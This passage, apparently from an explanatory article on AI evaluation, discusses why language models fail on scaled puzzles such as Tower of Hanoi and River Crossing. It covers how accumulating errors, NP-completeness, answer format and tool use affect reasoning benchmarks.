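| 12 | 4,095 | Almost never | 2% |

The model is equally good at every size, but its results fall off a cliff because the number of moves doubles with each disk.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks' labels shuffled so that a memorized solution wouldn't help. As the number of required moves grew, accuracy fell along the curve that the paper's model of small, accumulating errors predicts. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from language models that solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. With suitable software around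 them, language models can therefore get past the collapse at eight disks.

A constant error rate per move doesn't fully explain the results. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10. The River Crossing results fit a constant rate even less well. A model that solves 95% of five-disk towers must get more than 99.8% of its moves right, but to solve fewer than 5% of the 11-move crossings, it would have to get nearly one move in four wrong.

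The two puzzles are hard for different reasons. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule gives the next move, and the hard part is applying it hundreds of times without a mistake. In River Crossing, each trip must satisfy several constraints at once, and there are more trips to choose from. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for more puzzles. Models tended to fail at smaller sizes when a puzzle had many interacting constraints, like Sudoku, or many possible moves at each turn, like Rubik's Cube.

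A model's familiarity with a puzzle may matter too. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. They warn that without knowing a language model's training data, nobody can tell from computational complexity alone which of two puzzles is harder for it, so they mostly compare sizes of the same puzzle.

### NP-complete at two by two

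Many of the puzzles that evaluators scale up are NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a puzzle is quick to check, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially longer as the puzzle grows. NP-completeness describes the worst cases as the size increases without limit. Sudoku is NP-complete when the grid can be arbitrarily large, but the term doesn't apply to a grid of fixed size, such as the 9×9 puzzle in a newspaper.

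The label "NP-complete" can cover puzzles of very different sizes. A table in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) lists NP-complete puzzles at four levels of difficulty. One of them, Pattern, ranges from a 2×2 grid to a 25×25 grid, and the smallest version of another, Signpost, has only two cells.

Evaluators can't simply use a puzzle's size in place of its mathematical class. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, sorts its puzzles by how hard they proved in practice. In eight of its 15 puzzle types, the harder puzzles were also larger. In five, the extra difficulty came from something else, such as tighter constraints or hidden information, and in two the harder puzzles were shorter. *PetriBench* (2026), which generates reasoning tasks of adjustable complexity, likewise interprets its difficulty trends only within each type of task.

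Even for one type of puzzle, the answer format can distort how accuracy falls with difficulty. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) tested eight models on spatial puzzles at five levels of difficulty. When the models had to give a complete answer in a strict format, some models' accuracy fell unevenly as the puzzles got harder. It fell more smoothly when they could make one move at a time. All eight scored close to zero at the hardest level in both formats.

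Changing a few words in the instructions can move a puzzle into a different class. In the block-stacking puzzle, fast methods can find a plan close to the shortest, but finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Lawsen points out that the Apple study's prompt asked for the shortest plan, while its grader accepted any plan that worked, so models that followed the instructions were attempting a harder task than the one the researchers graded.

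In travel planning, too, requests in the same class can differ greatly in difficulty. Finding the cheapest order in which to visit a list of cities is NP-hard. But a customer with three cities has only six possible orders, and an assistant can check the price of each. With 15 cities there are 1.3 trillion orders, though the customer may be happy with a route that costs 2% more than the cheapest. Both requests belong to the same class, so the airline can infer almost nothing from the class about whether its assistant can help.

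### What changes when the model can run code

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) introduces a task in which only the depth of the problem changes. A hidden rule combines a series of randomly chosen terms. The model receives the terms found so far and some new data, and must cancel out the effect of all the known terms to identify the next one. An ordinary algorithm can find each term quickly. Because the rules are random, the model is very unlikely to have seen them in training.

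As the number of known terms grew, both small and frontier models became much worse at finding the next term, and the small models failed sooner. When the models could write and run code, their performance didn't collapse. The task and its mathematical class were the same with and without code, so the class couldn't have predicted the difference.

Recurrent models also benefit from external memory, as Delétang and colleagues found with stacks and tapes. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), recurrent models with a memory tool learned to solve logical graphs and then solved much larger ones, with up to 1,000 points. They improved less on the Tower of Hanoi, where the answer's length grows exponentially with the number of disks.

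Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools from their test, which they compare to a mathematics exam where students must integrate by hand so the teacher can see what they understand. This makes sense for studying how a model reasons unaided, but an airline whose assistant will be able to run code needs results for the assistant with its tools.

Even with tools, the strongest models do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D worlds in which a chain of events has to unfold correctly. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-step chains as on short ones. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

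*Openhagen Worlds* (2026), which tests scientific discovery, found a similar weakness in GPT-6.1 Sol, also running through Codex. In trial runs of three long campaigns, the model solved at most two of eight instances of each, while the benchmark's reference solver solved at least 80%. One campaign had 16 linked laws to discover, and the last answer depended on constants from the early laws. Another strong model could solve most of the benchmark's single questions and short campaigns, so the individual steps were probably not the main obstacle.

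Mathematics can still show that some tasks are impossible for a system, provided evaluators know the system's resources as well as the task. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can't reverse strings of every length, however well its developers train it. No model can list all 8,191 moves for the 13-disk Tower of Hanoi in a single answer of 64,000 tokens if each move takes ten tokens. That limit doesn't apply if the model writes a short program that prints the moves, or if a system prompts the model for one move at a time.
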